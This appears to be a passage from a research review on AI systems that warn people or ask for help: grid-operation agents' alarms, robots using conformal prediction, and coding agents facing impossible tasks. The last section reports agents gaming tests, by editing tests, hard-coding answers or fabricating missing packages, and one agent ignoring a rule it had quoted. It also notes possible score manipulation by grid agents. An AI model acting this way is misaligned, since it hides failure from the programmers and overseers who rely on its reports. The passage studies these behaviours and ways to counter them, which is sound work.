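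In a January scenario, SupremaciaChina sent an alarm 75 minutes before it failed and used up its budget. It then made a long series of switching actions that took the grid far from its usual layout, and it could not send another alarm as the failure approached. Xd_silly got through the same period with four actions and continued almost to the end of the week. When it failed, it had enough budget left for an alarm 20 minutes ahead. Over all the scenarios, SupremaciaChina had too little budget for an alarm 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for Xd_silly.

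In two other scenarios, both agents sent their last alarm at about the right time, but Marot and colleagues suspect this was luck, because the agents had no alarm budget left and would probably have sent another alarm later if they could.

Most alarms did not precede a failure. Xd_silly, the winner, sent 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the simulated weeks, and announced five failures. SupremaciaChina, the runner-up, sent 0.78 a day, or roughly 105, and announced four. Only about one alarm in 16 from the winner and one in 26 from the runner-up provided the best warning of a failure. Some of the others may have been reasonable, since the agent could have been in real difficulty and then recovered. The scoring penalised them only through the budget.

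Agents could also have manipulated the scoring. An agent that expected to lose the grid could have let it collapse 35 minutes after its last alarm to get the best timing score. Marot and colleagues looked for this in the failed scenarios and found no sign of it.

### Why a simple rule suited an agent that did nothing

Marot and colleagues also tested a simple rule that sent an alarm when a line was out of service and the grid had an overload. They paired it with each of two agents, one that took no action and an expert agent that simulated many possible actions and carried out the best. Neither agent completed any of the test's 24 scenarios, each of which lasted a month. The rule produced a successful alarm in 14 scenarios for the do-nothing agent but only 10 for the expert agent.

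If nobody acts, an overload on a grid that has already lost a line almost always leads to failure, so the rule describes the do-nothing agent's failures well. The expert agent can often remove the overload. The alarm is then false and uses up budget that the agent needs later. The failures this agent can't prevent tend to have more complicated causes.

The researchers found that alarms failed mainly because the agent had no budget left or because an attack had brought the grid down too quickly. They therefore added a second rule, which simulated the loss of each line the adversary could attack and sent an alarm if the predicted overload passed a threshold and there had been no recent alarm. Successful alarms rose from 14 to 21 for the do-nothing agent, but only from 10 to 13 for the expert.

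The improved rule still predicted what would happen to the grid if the agent took no further action. To predict the expert agent's failures, it would also have needed to predict that agent's actions. When failures are rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. Here the detection rate also fell, so engineers who replace an agent with a better one should test the alarms again.

### Naming the line instead of the time

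The 2021 agents had to predict when they would fail, although the main cause of failure was an attack at a random time. The 2023 edition removed this difficulty by requiring agents to name, before any attack, the lines whose loss they could not handle. Each such warning, called an alert, amounts to a prediction that the agent will lose the grid within an hour if the named line goes out of service.

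Grid2Op checks the prediction only if the adversary attacks the line. It then waits 12 steps, or one hour, and gives the following default rewards.

| After the attack | Alert on the line | No alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent keeps the grid running | −1 | 1 |
| The grid fails within the hour | 2 | −10 |

These numbers determine how cautious an agent should be. If p is the probability of failure after the loss of the line, an alert has an expected reward of 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1. Without an alert, the expected reward is −10p + (1 − p), or 1 − 11p. The alert is better when

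3p − 1 > 1 − 11p,

which means p > 1/7, or about 14%. An agent should therefore send an alert even if it is 80% confident that it could handle the loss.

An alert that names a line is more useful to an operator than the name of an area, because she can check the line's condition and prepare an action before anything happens. But the reward requires no minimum lead time. An alert counts even if the agent sends it just before the attack, and the failure may follow within minutes. The incentive to send it early is indirect. The agent doesn't know when an attack will come, so it has to keep the alert in place as long as the line remains critical.

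These rewards do not penalize an alert on a line that the adversary never attacks. This is fair as a test of prediction, because nobody can tell whether the agent would have failed. But a control room with alerts on half its lines would still be hard to work in, so an example agent in Grid2Op (2023) caps its own alerts. It simulates the loss of each line, ranks the results by severity and sends alerts for at most the worst 30%, provided that some line would reach 99% of its limit. The simulation leaves out how the agent would respond to the loss over the following hour, so, like the 2021 rule, it will tend to underestimate an agent that is good at recovering.

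The 2023 grid was larger, with 118 substations and 186 lines, and entrants were also scored on making full use of renewable energy. Artelys won, and its white paper, *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), gives assistant scores of 61.13, 48.97 and 46.55 for the top three. These scores rated how well the agents anticipated attacks they would not survive. Artelys trailed the runner-up slightly on operation and clearly on renewable energy. The published totals fit weights of 60% for operation, 15% for renewable energy and 25% for the assistant score. With those weights, Artelys would have lost without its better alerts. Artelys doesn't report how many of its alerts were correct, so readers can't tell from the scores how often an operator could have relied on them.

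### Learning to predict failures

Marot and colleagues had suggested that a trained model might predict failures better than a rule. To collect the data to try this, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) ran three agents on a full 118-bus grid through 1,662 week-long scenarios, ten times each. One agent did nothing, while the other two rearranged connections at substations. *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization* reports 39,635 failures across these runs.

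The researchers first used a clustering algorithm to sort the failures into five groups. In the group they named "disconnected power lines", nearly four lines were out of service on average just before the failure, and the most heavily loaded line carried 143% of its limit. This group contained 56% of the do-nothing agent's failures but only 12% of each active agent's. About 60% of the active agents' failures fell into a group in which the agent had changed many substations. In that group, fewer than one line was out on average, and the highest load was only 103% of the limit. These figures come from a different grid and different agents, but they support the explanation for the 2021 results. A rule that checks for an overload and a disconnected line has much less to detect when an active agent is about to fail.

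Lehna and colleagues then trained models to look at the state of the grid and choose among four outcomes: the grid survives, or it fails in 25, 15 or 5 minutes. The best model, which combines many decision trees, chose correctly in 82% of cases, though it did not have to identify which of the five types of failure was coming. Ignoring timing, it correctly predicted survival or failure in 87% of cases. The grid survived in half of the cases, so a model that always predicted survival would have scored 50%. The researchers had selected surviving states with heavily loaded lines, so these cases were not easy.

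The model was least reliable well before a failure, when a warning would have been most useful. Five minutes before a failure, it gave the correct outcome an average probability of 81%, but that is too late for an operator by the 2021 standard. Twenty-five minutes before, it wrongly predicted in 38% of cases that the grid would survive. The researchers point out that a grid at this stage may look much like one that will survive, until an attack changes the situation.

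Failures are also much rarer in normal operation than in the test data. Suppose only 1 in 100 heavily loaded states is 25 minutes from failure. Suppose also that the model detects 62% of these and gives a false alarm in 10% of the others, as its average probabilities roughly suggest. About 6% of its alarms would then be real. An operator would need a much stricter alarm threshold, which would miss more failures.

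An alarm based on the grid's current state can come too late. Whenever the adversary cut the line between substations 21 and 22, the only nearby generator overloaded the remaining lines and a cascade followed in fewer than three steps. This caused 4,057 of the failures, about one in ten. No alarm raised after the attack could have come 35 minutes before the collapse, and no action available to the agents would have prevented it. An alert of the 2023 kind could have identified the line days earlier. Lehna and colleagues call this a design error in the simulated grid and suggest that future agents may need to be able to shed load.

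Another approach is to give the agent a better fallback. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, adds a "shield" that simulates each proposed action one step ahead. If the action would overload a line, the shield substitutes a more conservative action. On a small 14-bus grid without deliberate outages, an agent with a shield lasted 188 of 200 steps on average, compared with 164 for one without. A shield can only choose among available actions, so the grid still needs an operator when none of them is safe. Malik treats frequent interventions by the shield as a sign that the agent's policy fits the grid's limits poorly, and a monitor could count these interventions to give an early warning.

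### The missing operator

No person received any of the alarms in the 2021 competition. After each alarm, the agent carried on alone until the week ended or the grid failed. The competition therefore measured whether alarms arrived within a set time window, but could not measure whether an operator would have understood them or saved the grid.

The organisers chose 35 minutes as the ideal and noted that later competitions might adjust it. This is compatible with Bainbridge's figure of 15 to 30 minutes for getting a feel for the process, which would leave an operator 5 to 20 minutes to act. An alarm 15 minutes ahead also counted as valid, but by Bainbridge's figure it would have left her no time.

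The budget is an even rougher model of a person. Marot and colleagues say that a relevant warning strengthens the operator's relationship with the assistant and an irrelevant one weakens it, but the formula deducts exactly 1 for either. In the model, attention also recovers as fast during a storm as on a quiet night, and the operator responds as well to the tenth false alarm as to the first. The budget discourages agents from sending constant alarms, but it can't be used to determine how many a control room would tolerate.

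Researchers could use the same simulator to test the alarms with human operators. The operators would take over failing scenarios after alarms that came at different lead times and either did or did not name the correct area, and the researchers would record how often they saved the grid. AI4REALNET, the European project behind the AINETUS assistant, has prepared part of what such a test needs. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's report for the year to September 2025, describes 62 performance measures, 12 scenarios and protocols for assessing operators' workload and trust. It also mentions better failure prediction with neural networks that represent the structure of the grid, but it gives no results from tests with operators.

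*AINETUS*, a presentation by project coordinator Bessa, divides the assistant's alarm functions into failure prediction, uncertainty estimates and a dashboard of explanations. The project planned to integrate the components in April 2026 on a virtual machine at RTE. This would test whether they work together, a much earlier stage than giving them to operators on shift. The project runs until March 2027, when its last software release is planned.

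### What EU law will require

Bessa also wants more testing with people, in line with the EU AI Act. The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in managing and operating the electricity supply. An assistant that only recommends actions may be such a component, depending on what happens if it fails.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or override its output, or stop the system. An alarm before failure would help people understand the system's limits and notice abnormal behavior, but the article does not prescribe one, nor does it set a minimum lead time or a limit on false alarms.

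Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers have to state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. For a failure predictor like the one Lehna and colleagues built, operators would learn little from a single figure of 87%. They would need to know its accuracy at each lead time and how many false alarms to expect on an ordinary day. The article also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this.

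These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

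## Robots that ask for help when several actions look plausible

A household robot can ask the person who gave the instruction, and she usually knows the answer, whereas nobody answered the alarms in RTE's competition. Suppose she says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The robot's planner may confidently pick the metal one, which could damage the microwave or start a fire. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask.

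KnowNo's results are out of date as a measure of what robots can do, because it used PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 as planners, and much stronger language models have since replaced them. The method still matters because it comes with a mathematical guarantee, and researchers now use the same statistics to set alarm thresholds for newer robots.

### From a list of options to a question

The language model receives a text description of the scene, the instruction and a few worked examples. It lists four possible next actions that differ in meaning. The program adds a fifth entry, "an option not listed here", shuffles the list and labels the entries A to E. It then asks the model for the letter of the correct option and reads off the probability the model assigns to each letter. The program uses these probabilities as confidence scores and keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold. If exactly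 one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the operator, here the person who gave the instruction, to choose from the remaining options.

The robot scores the letter that labels each option, rather than the full sentence, because a language model tends to give a long sentence a lower probability than a short one, whatever the two sentences mean. When Ren and colleagues tried scoring whole sentences, the robot asked for help every time on the instructions whose options varied most in length, compared with 79% of the time when it scored letters.

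The fifth entry covers the possibility that all four candidates are wrong. Without this entry, the four scores would still have to add up to 1, so a bad action could look convincing. If the operator picks the fifth entry, she also tells the robot which action it missed. The robot has to ask when this is the only entry left, because it has no action to carry out. It also asks when no entry reaches the threshold. Both cases are like the empty panel in the grid control room, except that here the operator is told that the decision is hers.

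### Setting the threshold from past cases

KnowNo sets its threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers, called calibration cases. For each one, the program computes a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer.

Suppose there are 19 calibration cases and the designer permits an error rate of 10%. With n cases and a permitted error rate α, the cutoff is the score at position

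⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18,

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. If the 18th smallest score is 0.70, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.30. It acts at once if one action has 0.86. With 0.46 for the plastic bowl and 0.41 for the metal one, it keeps both and asks. If the five scores are 0.28, 0.24, 0.20, 0.16 and 0.12, it keeps none and asks.

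*Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) explains why this works. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 among all 20 scores. The right option stays in the set when that score is at or below the cutoff, which is true for 18 of the 20 ranks, so the chance of keeping it is 90%.

In its general form, the guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the right option) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

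The upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) stress in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the lower limit holds however bad the model's confidence scores are. A poor model produces larger sets, so the robot asks for help more often. GPT-3.5, for instance, tended to choose the letters D and E regardless of what they stood for. In the kitchen tasks described below, it still met its 85% target for correct plans, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for PaLM 2.

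The method also needs enough cases. With eight cases and a 10% error rate, the formula sets the cutoff at the ninth smallest score, but there are only eight scores. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the method then returns every possible answer. A robot using it would ask for help every time.

### What the guarantee assumes and leaves out

The main assumption is that new cases resemble the calibration cases. More exactly, the two must be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would not change their joint probabilities. To turn a guarantee about sets into one about finished tasks, Ren and colleagues also assume that the text describes every relevant object, that the operator always answers correctly and that the robot can physically carry out the action it chooses.

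Even then, the guarantee applies to the average over all tasks, not to any particular one. If half the instructions are easy and half are hard, a robot could be right 99% of the time on the easy ones and 81% on the hard ones and still reach 90% overall. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the simple score used here tends to produce this pattern, with too many errors on hard cases and fewer than necessary on easy ones. The operator therefore can't take 90% as the chance that the robot has understood her request about the bowl.

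The 90% is also an average over all the sets of calibration cases that the designer might have collected. A set of 19 unusually easy cases would make the cutoff for keeping options too strict. By my calculation from the standard formula, about one in twelve sets of 19 cases would produce a cutoff that keeps the right option less than 80% of the time.

Ren and colleagues use 400 calibration cases and a more cautious cutoff so that the guarantee holds for 99% of possible calibration sets. When the permitted error rate is 15%, they aim for about 11%.

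Tasks with several steps need a further adjustment, because a robot that is right 90% of the time at each of three independent steps gets all three right only 73% of the time. Ren and colleagues treat the whole sequence as one case and score it by the lowest confidence the model gave to a correct action at any step, so that the threshold covers the whole task.

### How often the robot asked

The researchers compared KnowNo with a robot that never asked for help and with a simpler rule, which adds options from most to least confident until their combined confidence passes a set level. They tuned the simpler rule to produce the same share of correct plans as KnowNo, so they could compare how much help each method needed. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food to suit a person's tastes, with information about only some of them. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched, stored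 or threw away objects.

| Task and method | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Trials with a question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food, simpler rule | none guaranteed | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food, no help | none | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | none guaranteed | 87% | 75% | 81% |
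| Kitchen, no help | none | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking nearly doubled the share of completed sorting tasks, but the robot asked at least once in almost every trial. The researchers deliberately made many instructions ambiguous, so these rates don't predict how often a robot would ask in an ordinary home. The rate of asking also depended on the type of ambiguity. In a simulation with blocks and bowls and an 85% target, KnowNo asked in 18% of cases when the instruction used an unusual word for an object, 69% when it left the direction vague ("next to the bowl") and 79% when it left the number vague ("a few blocks").

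The guarantee covered only the robot's choice of action, not its execution. In the kitchen, the robot chose correctly in 87% of cases but completed only 76% of the tasks, below the 85% target. Failed movements account for the gap, since its physical actions succeeded about 86% of the time and 0.87 × 0.86 is about 0.75.

KnowNo can also fail to ask when an instruction is ambiguous. In one kitchen case, the robot was told to put the soda in the drawer, and there were two drawers. KnowNo kept only the top drawer as an option, which happened to be what the person meant. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the language model's bias towards top drawers. If the person had meant the middle drawer, the robot would have used the wrong one without asking, and the error would have counted towards the permitted 15%.

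The grid competition limited the number of alarms, whereas KnowNo limits failures and lets the number of questions vary. Unlike the deferral rule, it assigns no penalty for using the operator's time. Its experiments assume an operator who never tires or answers wrongly, so they can't show how her answers would change after many questions in a day.

### Detecting failure while the robot moves

A robot using KnowNo asks for help before it acts, so it gives no warning if the bowl then slips from its gripper. Many newer robots also have no list of options to ask about, because they run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *SAFE* (2025) cites success rates of 80–90% for such models on familiar tasks and 30–60% on new ones. Researchers have therefore built monitors that track a run and raise an alarm when it seems to be failing.

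Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained monitors on successful runs only. The score they designed rises when the camera images and the robot's position look unlike those in successful runs. Conformal prediction then sets a threshold for the score at each moment of the task. The permitted error rate limits the share of successful runs that set off a false alarm, but it doesn't limit the number of missed failures. In KnowNo, by contrast, a 10% rate limits how often the right action is missing from the set.

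The best monitor in each test averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on real robots that folded towels and wiped up spills. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs left alone, so guessing scores 50%. A monitor at 76% might catch 76% of failures and interrupt 24% of successful runs. A designer who had to pick one monitor in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy, because these averages use whichever monitor did best in each test.

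Many of the alarms came just as the failure became visible, such as when a part slipped out of the gripper or a towel fold went wrong. That is early enough to stop the robot, but it gives an operator no advance warning. An earlier method, STAC, checks whether successive plans for the same movements agree. In the simulations, it usually raised its alarm after a successful run would have finished. It also took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for the new score.

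A monitor that reacts to anything unfamiliar will also interrupt a robot that is handling something new well. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a monitor that raises an alarm only when the observations stay unfamiliar for a while and the robot's proposed actions are too scattered to form clear alternatives. Going left or right around an obstacle doesn't count as uncertainty if both routes are well defined. The researchers report higher accuracy and earlier detection than existing methods across five environments. Because it requires both signs, the monitor misses failures in which the robot moves confidently in the wrong direction.

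The detector in *SAFE* uses the internal signals of the robot's model and learns from both successful and failed runs. In simulation, its better version reached 78% on tasks outside its training, compared with 74% for the best rival. The percentage is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a successful one, and guessing would give 50%.

*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) retested several detectors under harder conditions, with three tasks for training and seven for testing. The earlier study had used seven of the same ten tasks for training and three for testing. The table gives the same measure for the seven test tasks with three robot models.

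| Detector | π0 | π0-FAST | OpenVLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STAC, single-sample version | 64.2% | 73.3% | not applicable |
| Score from Xu and colleagues | 67.3% | 81.1% | 54.8% |
| *SAFE*, simpler network | 67.7% | 69.5% | 54.5% |
| FailureSpot, simpler network | 81.8% | 82.6% | 50.3% |

With OpenVLA, none of these detectors was much better than guessing, and FailureSpot was the weakest. Its gains on the other two models came partly from better labels. The earlier detector was trained on failed runs in which every moment was labeled as failure, including the normal beginning. Ma and colleagues went through the runs frame by frame and marked when the robot first went off course. At its most accurate setting, FailureSpot's average alarm came before the average marked moment. This is encouraging, but very early alarms in some runs could offset late ones in others. The timing is also given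 as a fraction of the run, not in seconds, so it doesn't show how long an operator would have to act.

A robot can fail while its successive plans agree with each other, as Ma and colleagues found when π0 often repeated the same unsuccessful grasp. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel that pairs STAC with a vision-language model, which uses video to assess whether the task is progressing. This check can catch a stalled robot, but Römer and colleagues object that it responds only once the error is visible.

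The operator also can't judge from a limit on false alarms how far to trust an alarm. If the robot rarely fails, most of the alarms may still be false, as with the grid assistant.

### When the surroundings change

The strongest objection to conformal prediction is that its guarantee lapses when the environment changes, which is when a robot is most likely to need help. Engineers call it a distribution shift when a system meets conditions that differ from those it was built or trained for. Suppose every bowl in the calibration cases was plastic, and then someone buys a metal one. If the planner gives a score of 0.9 to putting it in the microwave, the robot acts without asking. Engineers can't use the 10% error rate to predict how often this will happen.

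*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a limit on the damage. Let d be the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. With N calibration cases, the permitted error rate ε rises to at most

ε + (N / (N + 1)) × (2d − d²).

With 19 cases and ε = 10%, a distance of 0.1 raises the limit on the error rate to 28%, and a distance of 0.3 raises it to 58%. The actual error rate may be much lower, but a designer rarely knows the distance when conditions have just changed.

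Xu and colleagues tested how well the old thresholds worked after a shift. In simulation, they moved a camera by 10 centimetres during the run, and the thresholds still worked well. On real robots, they crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or replaced the usual white and grey towels with a green one. Most monitors became less accurate, and some flagged nearly every run as a failure, including the successful ones. The guarantee no longer held, but the monitors raised too many alarms rather than too few. A score that measures unfamiliarity tends to rise after a change. KnowNo relies instead on a planner's confidence, which doesn't necessarily fall, so it is more likely to fail without asking for help.

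Recalibration is the most direct remedy. When Xu and colleagues set new thresholds from successful runs in the changed conditions, the monitors on the real robots generally improved. But someone has to collect those runs first, and until then the robot works without a valid threshold. Ren and colleagues took about an hour and a half to label 400 single-step cases, and about four hours for tasks with several steps. Recalibration can also make poor work look normal. Many of the successful runs in the changed conditions were slow or jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest that some should perhaps count as failures.

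An adaptive threshold changes a little after every labelled case. In a common version, the cutoff on the nonconformity score rises after each miss, so that the robot keeps more options, and falls slightly after each success. With a 10% error rate and a step size of 0.05, a miss raises the cutoff by 0.045 and a success lowers it by 0.005, so nine successes cancel one miss. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends this approach to cases where people give feedback only occasionally. In its experiments, the robot detected changes in what its human teacher wanted and asked for more feedback. The guarantee holds only in the long run, so errors can still cluster just after a change. The threshold also doesn't adjust after a mistake that nobody reports.

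Designers can instead build in a margin beforehand. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes thresholds that remain valid as long as the new conditions stay within a stated distance of the old ones. The designer has to guess that distance, and a larger guess leads to more questions or alarms even when conditions have not changed. Updating the robot's controller can also cause a shift, because the robot then behaves differently and meets different situations. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a similar margin to allow for this.

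A separate shift detector compares new cases with the calibration cases and reports when they no longer match. One simple version computes the share of all scores, including the new one, that are at least as extreme as the new score. With 19 calibration cases, this share is never below 1 in 20, and one ordinary case in 20 will reach that minimum by chance. The detector therefore needs a run of low values before it reports a shift, so small shifts take time to confirm.

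*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested language models, not robots, on decisions in ten changed environments. One of its detectors detected changes in how common each answer was that all the others missed. But choosing how to handle each case based on the detected change added little, and a single cautious threshold did best. If this holds for robots, being cautious from the start may help more than tailoring the response to each change.

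A robot that detects a shift could stop using its threshold and ask about every action for a while. Each answer would supply a new calibration case. After nine answers, the formula for a 10% error rate again gives a usable threshold, the highest of the nine scores. But about one in seven thresholds set this way would keep the right option among the robot's candidates less than 80% of the time. The operator should therefore expect to answer many more questions before letting the robot decide alone.

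## Coding agents given tasks that cannot be done

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read and edit files, run commands and execute tests in a software project. It chooses each step based on the last result and continues until it reports that it has finished, asks a question or reaches a limit. Anthropic's Claude Code has a typical arrangement. According to its entry in the AI Agent Index, it needs permission to run commands and edit files, but users can switch to automatic approval and let it take many steps alone. The programmer operating it may then look only at the final result.

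A coding agent that can't do its task can often make it look done. Programmers usually judge success by running tests, which the agent may be able to pass without solving the problem. When the tests pass, the programmer assumes the software works, so the failure goes unnoticed.

### Tests that contradict the specification

To measure how often coding agents cheat, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, a set of tasks that no agent can pass honestly. For example, a specification might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one of the tests requires the function to reject 7. The instructions tell the agent to follow the specification when it conflicts with the tests, and not to edit the tests. An agent can therefore pass only by breaking its instructions, which the researchers count as cheating.

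They used a language model to make two versions of each task. One changes the expected answer in a single test, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. They took 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, and 349 from SWE-bench, which uses real bug reports from large open-source projects. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran each changed test against the project's known correct fix and against the unfixed code, and discarded the task if either passed. They skipped this check for LiveCodeBench because they had no standard solutions for its problems.

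The researchers tested four models from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini), three Claude models from Anthropic (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7) and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed test and on 54% of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9% of the short problems with one changed test. o3 cheated on 49% of the contradictory SWE-bench tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 on 50%. Some agents edited the tests despite the instruction not to, while others wrote code that passed the tests but didn't meet the specification.

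All these models are now old, but *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested newer Claude models on the short problems. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), compared with 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5. These rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier one for short problems, because Ghosh's agents had tools and three submissions, while the earlier ones had no tools and up to ten submissions. Sonnet cheated only on tasks with one changed test, where its rate was 43%.

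The agents also cheated early. In Ghosh's records, the median case occurred on the agent's fourth turn, and in 16 of 55 cases the agent wrote the offending code before running any tests. The number of earlier failed test runs predicted cheating no better than chance. A monitor that alerted the programmer only after several failures would therefore have missed much of the cheating.

### An option to stop

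An instruction to stop can greatly reduce cheating on short problems. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when given contradictory tests and a loose prompt. The rate fell to 1% when the prompt told it to stop, identify the flawed test and explain the flaw. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. On the SWE-bench tasks, however, a similarly strict prompt reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

One reason may be that the agent had no way to quit. It had to complete a fixed number of turns, and after each failed submission it received the test results and another chance. In another condition, Zhong and colleagues told the agent to submit a fixed phrase asking for human intervention if it found an error in the task. Submitting the phrase ended the run immediately. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% (from about 188 tasks to 31), and o3's fell from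 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The researchers recommend the option and describe the loss of performance on the original, solvable tasks as relatively small.

As in the grid competition, no person read these requests, so the experiment tested only whether agents would stop.

Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents solved fewer of the ordinary tasks, since honest programmers use tests too. Making the tests read-only let the agents solve more of those tasks than hiding the tests did. It reduced cheating most in models that cheated mainly by editing tests, such as Claude Opus 4.1.

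### Why a reporting tool may go unused

A way to report a problem helps only if the agent uses it. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested eight models on nine solvable problems with defective checks, so that a correct answer could fail. Some agents had a tool for reporting a defect to an independent authority, and some had a written policy that prohibited editing the tests or hard-coding answers.

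| What the agent had | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction in the prompt | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The written policy | 9.7% |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% |

With both, six of the eight models never cheated, and all the remaining cases of cheating came from two Gemini models. The tool's instructions also said that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, so part of the tool's effect may come from that advice. Nine problems are also too few to show how well the result applies to other kinds of defect.

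An agent can hide failure in a different way when a component is missing. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) asked agents to set up projects that needed a software package they couldn't legitimately obtain. In one project, the package was on a company server that the agent couldn't reach. The tests could pass only if the agent invented a replacement or changed the tests. Matter built a simple agent for these trials and ran it with two models, 16 times per model in each condition.

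| Condition | Qwen3.5-Plus cheated | GPT-5.6 Luna cheated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No countermeasure | 16 | 16 |
| Reporting tool | 16 | 16 |
| Reporting tool and general policy | 16 | 5 |
| The same, with a rule against replacement packages | 2 | 0 |
| Direct instruction to stop and explain | 3 | 0 |
| Direct instruction, reporting tool, and a report ends the run | 0 | 0 |

Neither model used the reporting tool when it came without a policy. A general policy against cheating wasn't enough to make Qwen use it either, perhaps because the policy mentioned fake data but not fake packages. In logs from Matter's earlier experiments, one agent quoted a rule against replacements, acknowledged that it should report failure, and then built the package anyway, describing this as "providing the missing dependency".

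Under the direct instruction alone, the 13 Qwen runs that didn't cheat continued to the 60-step limit without reporting the problem. When filing a report automatically ended the run, 15 of the 16 runs ended with a report. Matter never tested this combination without the automatic ending, so we don't know how much the ending contributed. With only 16 runs, the difference between three cheating runs and none could also be chance.

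The program around the model also affected the results. Matter added the most effective combination to two existing set-up agents, both using Qwen. In Repo2Run, the agent still cheated in all 16 runs when it had to request the report as a text command, and in 13 when reporting was a built-in tool. Repo2Run also reminded the agent after every step to get the tests to pass. Once Matter removed this reminder and replaced the main prompt with one that put less weight on passing, all 16 runs ended in a report. In SetupX, the built-in tool was enough to reduce cheating from 15 runs to none.

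### What developers and outside testers report

Developers publish a system card with a new model, describing its tests and known risks. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1 included impossible tasks, but Zhong and colleagues note that the card did not disclose how Anthropic built or scored them. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the card for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in June 2026, acknowledges instances of cheating on tasks and fabrication. Without knowing how a test was designed, a programmer can't judge whether a low cheating rate means that the agent stops honestly or that the tasks offered few chances to cheat.

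*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), by independent researchers, describes a way to build tests for missing tools. Several agents attempt each task with a fixed set of tools. To make the task infeasible, the researchers then remove the tools that appear in every successful run. The method could wrongly label a task infeasible if some untried route avoids the missing tools, so it depends on a varied set of successful runs.

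Coding agents tend to stop too rarely when a task cannot be done. Gomez cites a 2026 study by Luo and colleagues in which 13 models faced such tasks. Most stopped in fewer than half of the cases where they should have, and stopped promptly even less often.

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that release. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software, and the estimate depended on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

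| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

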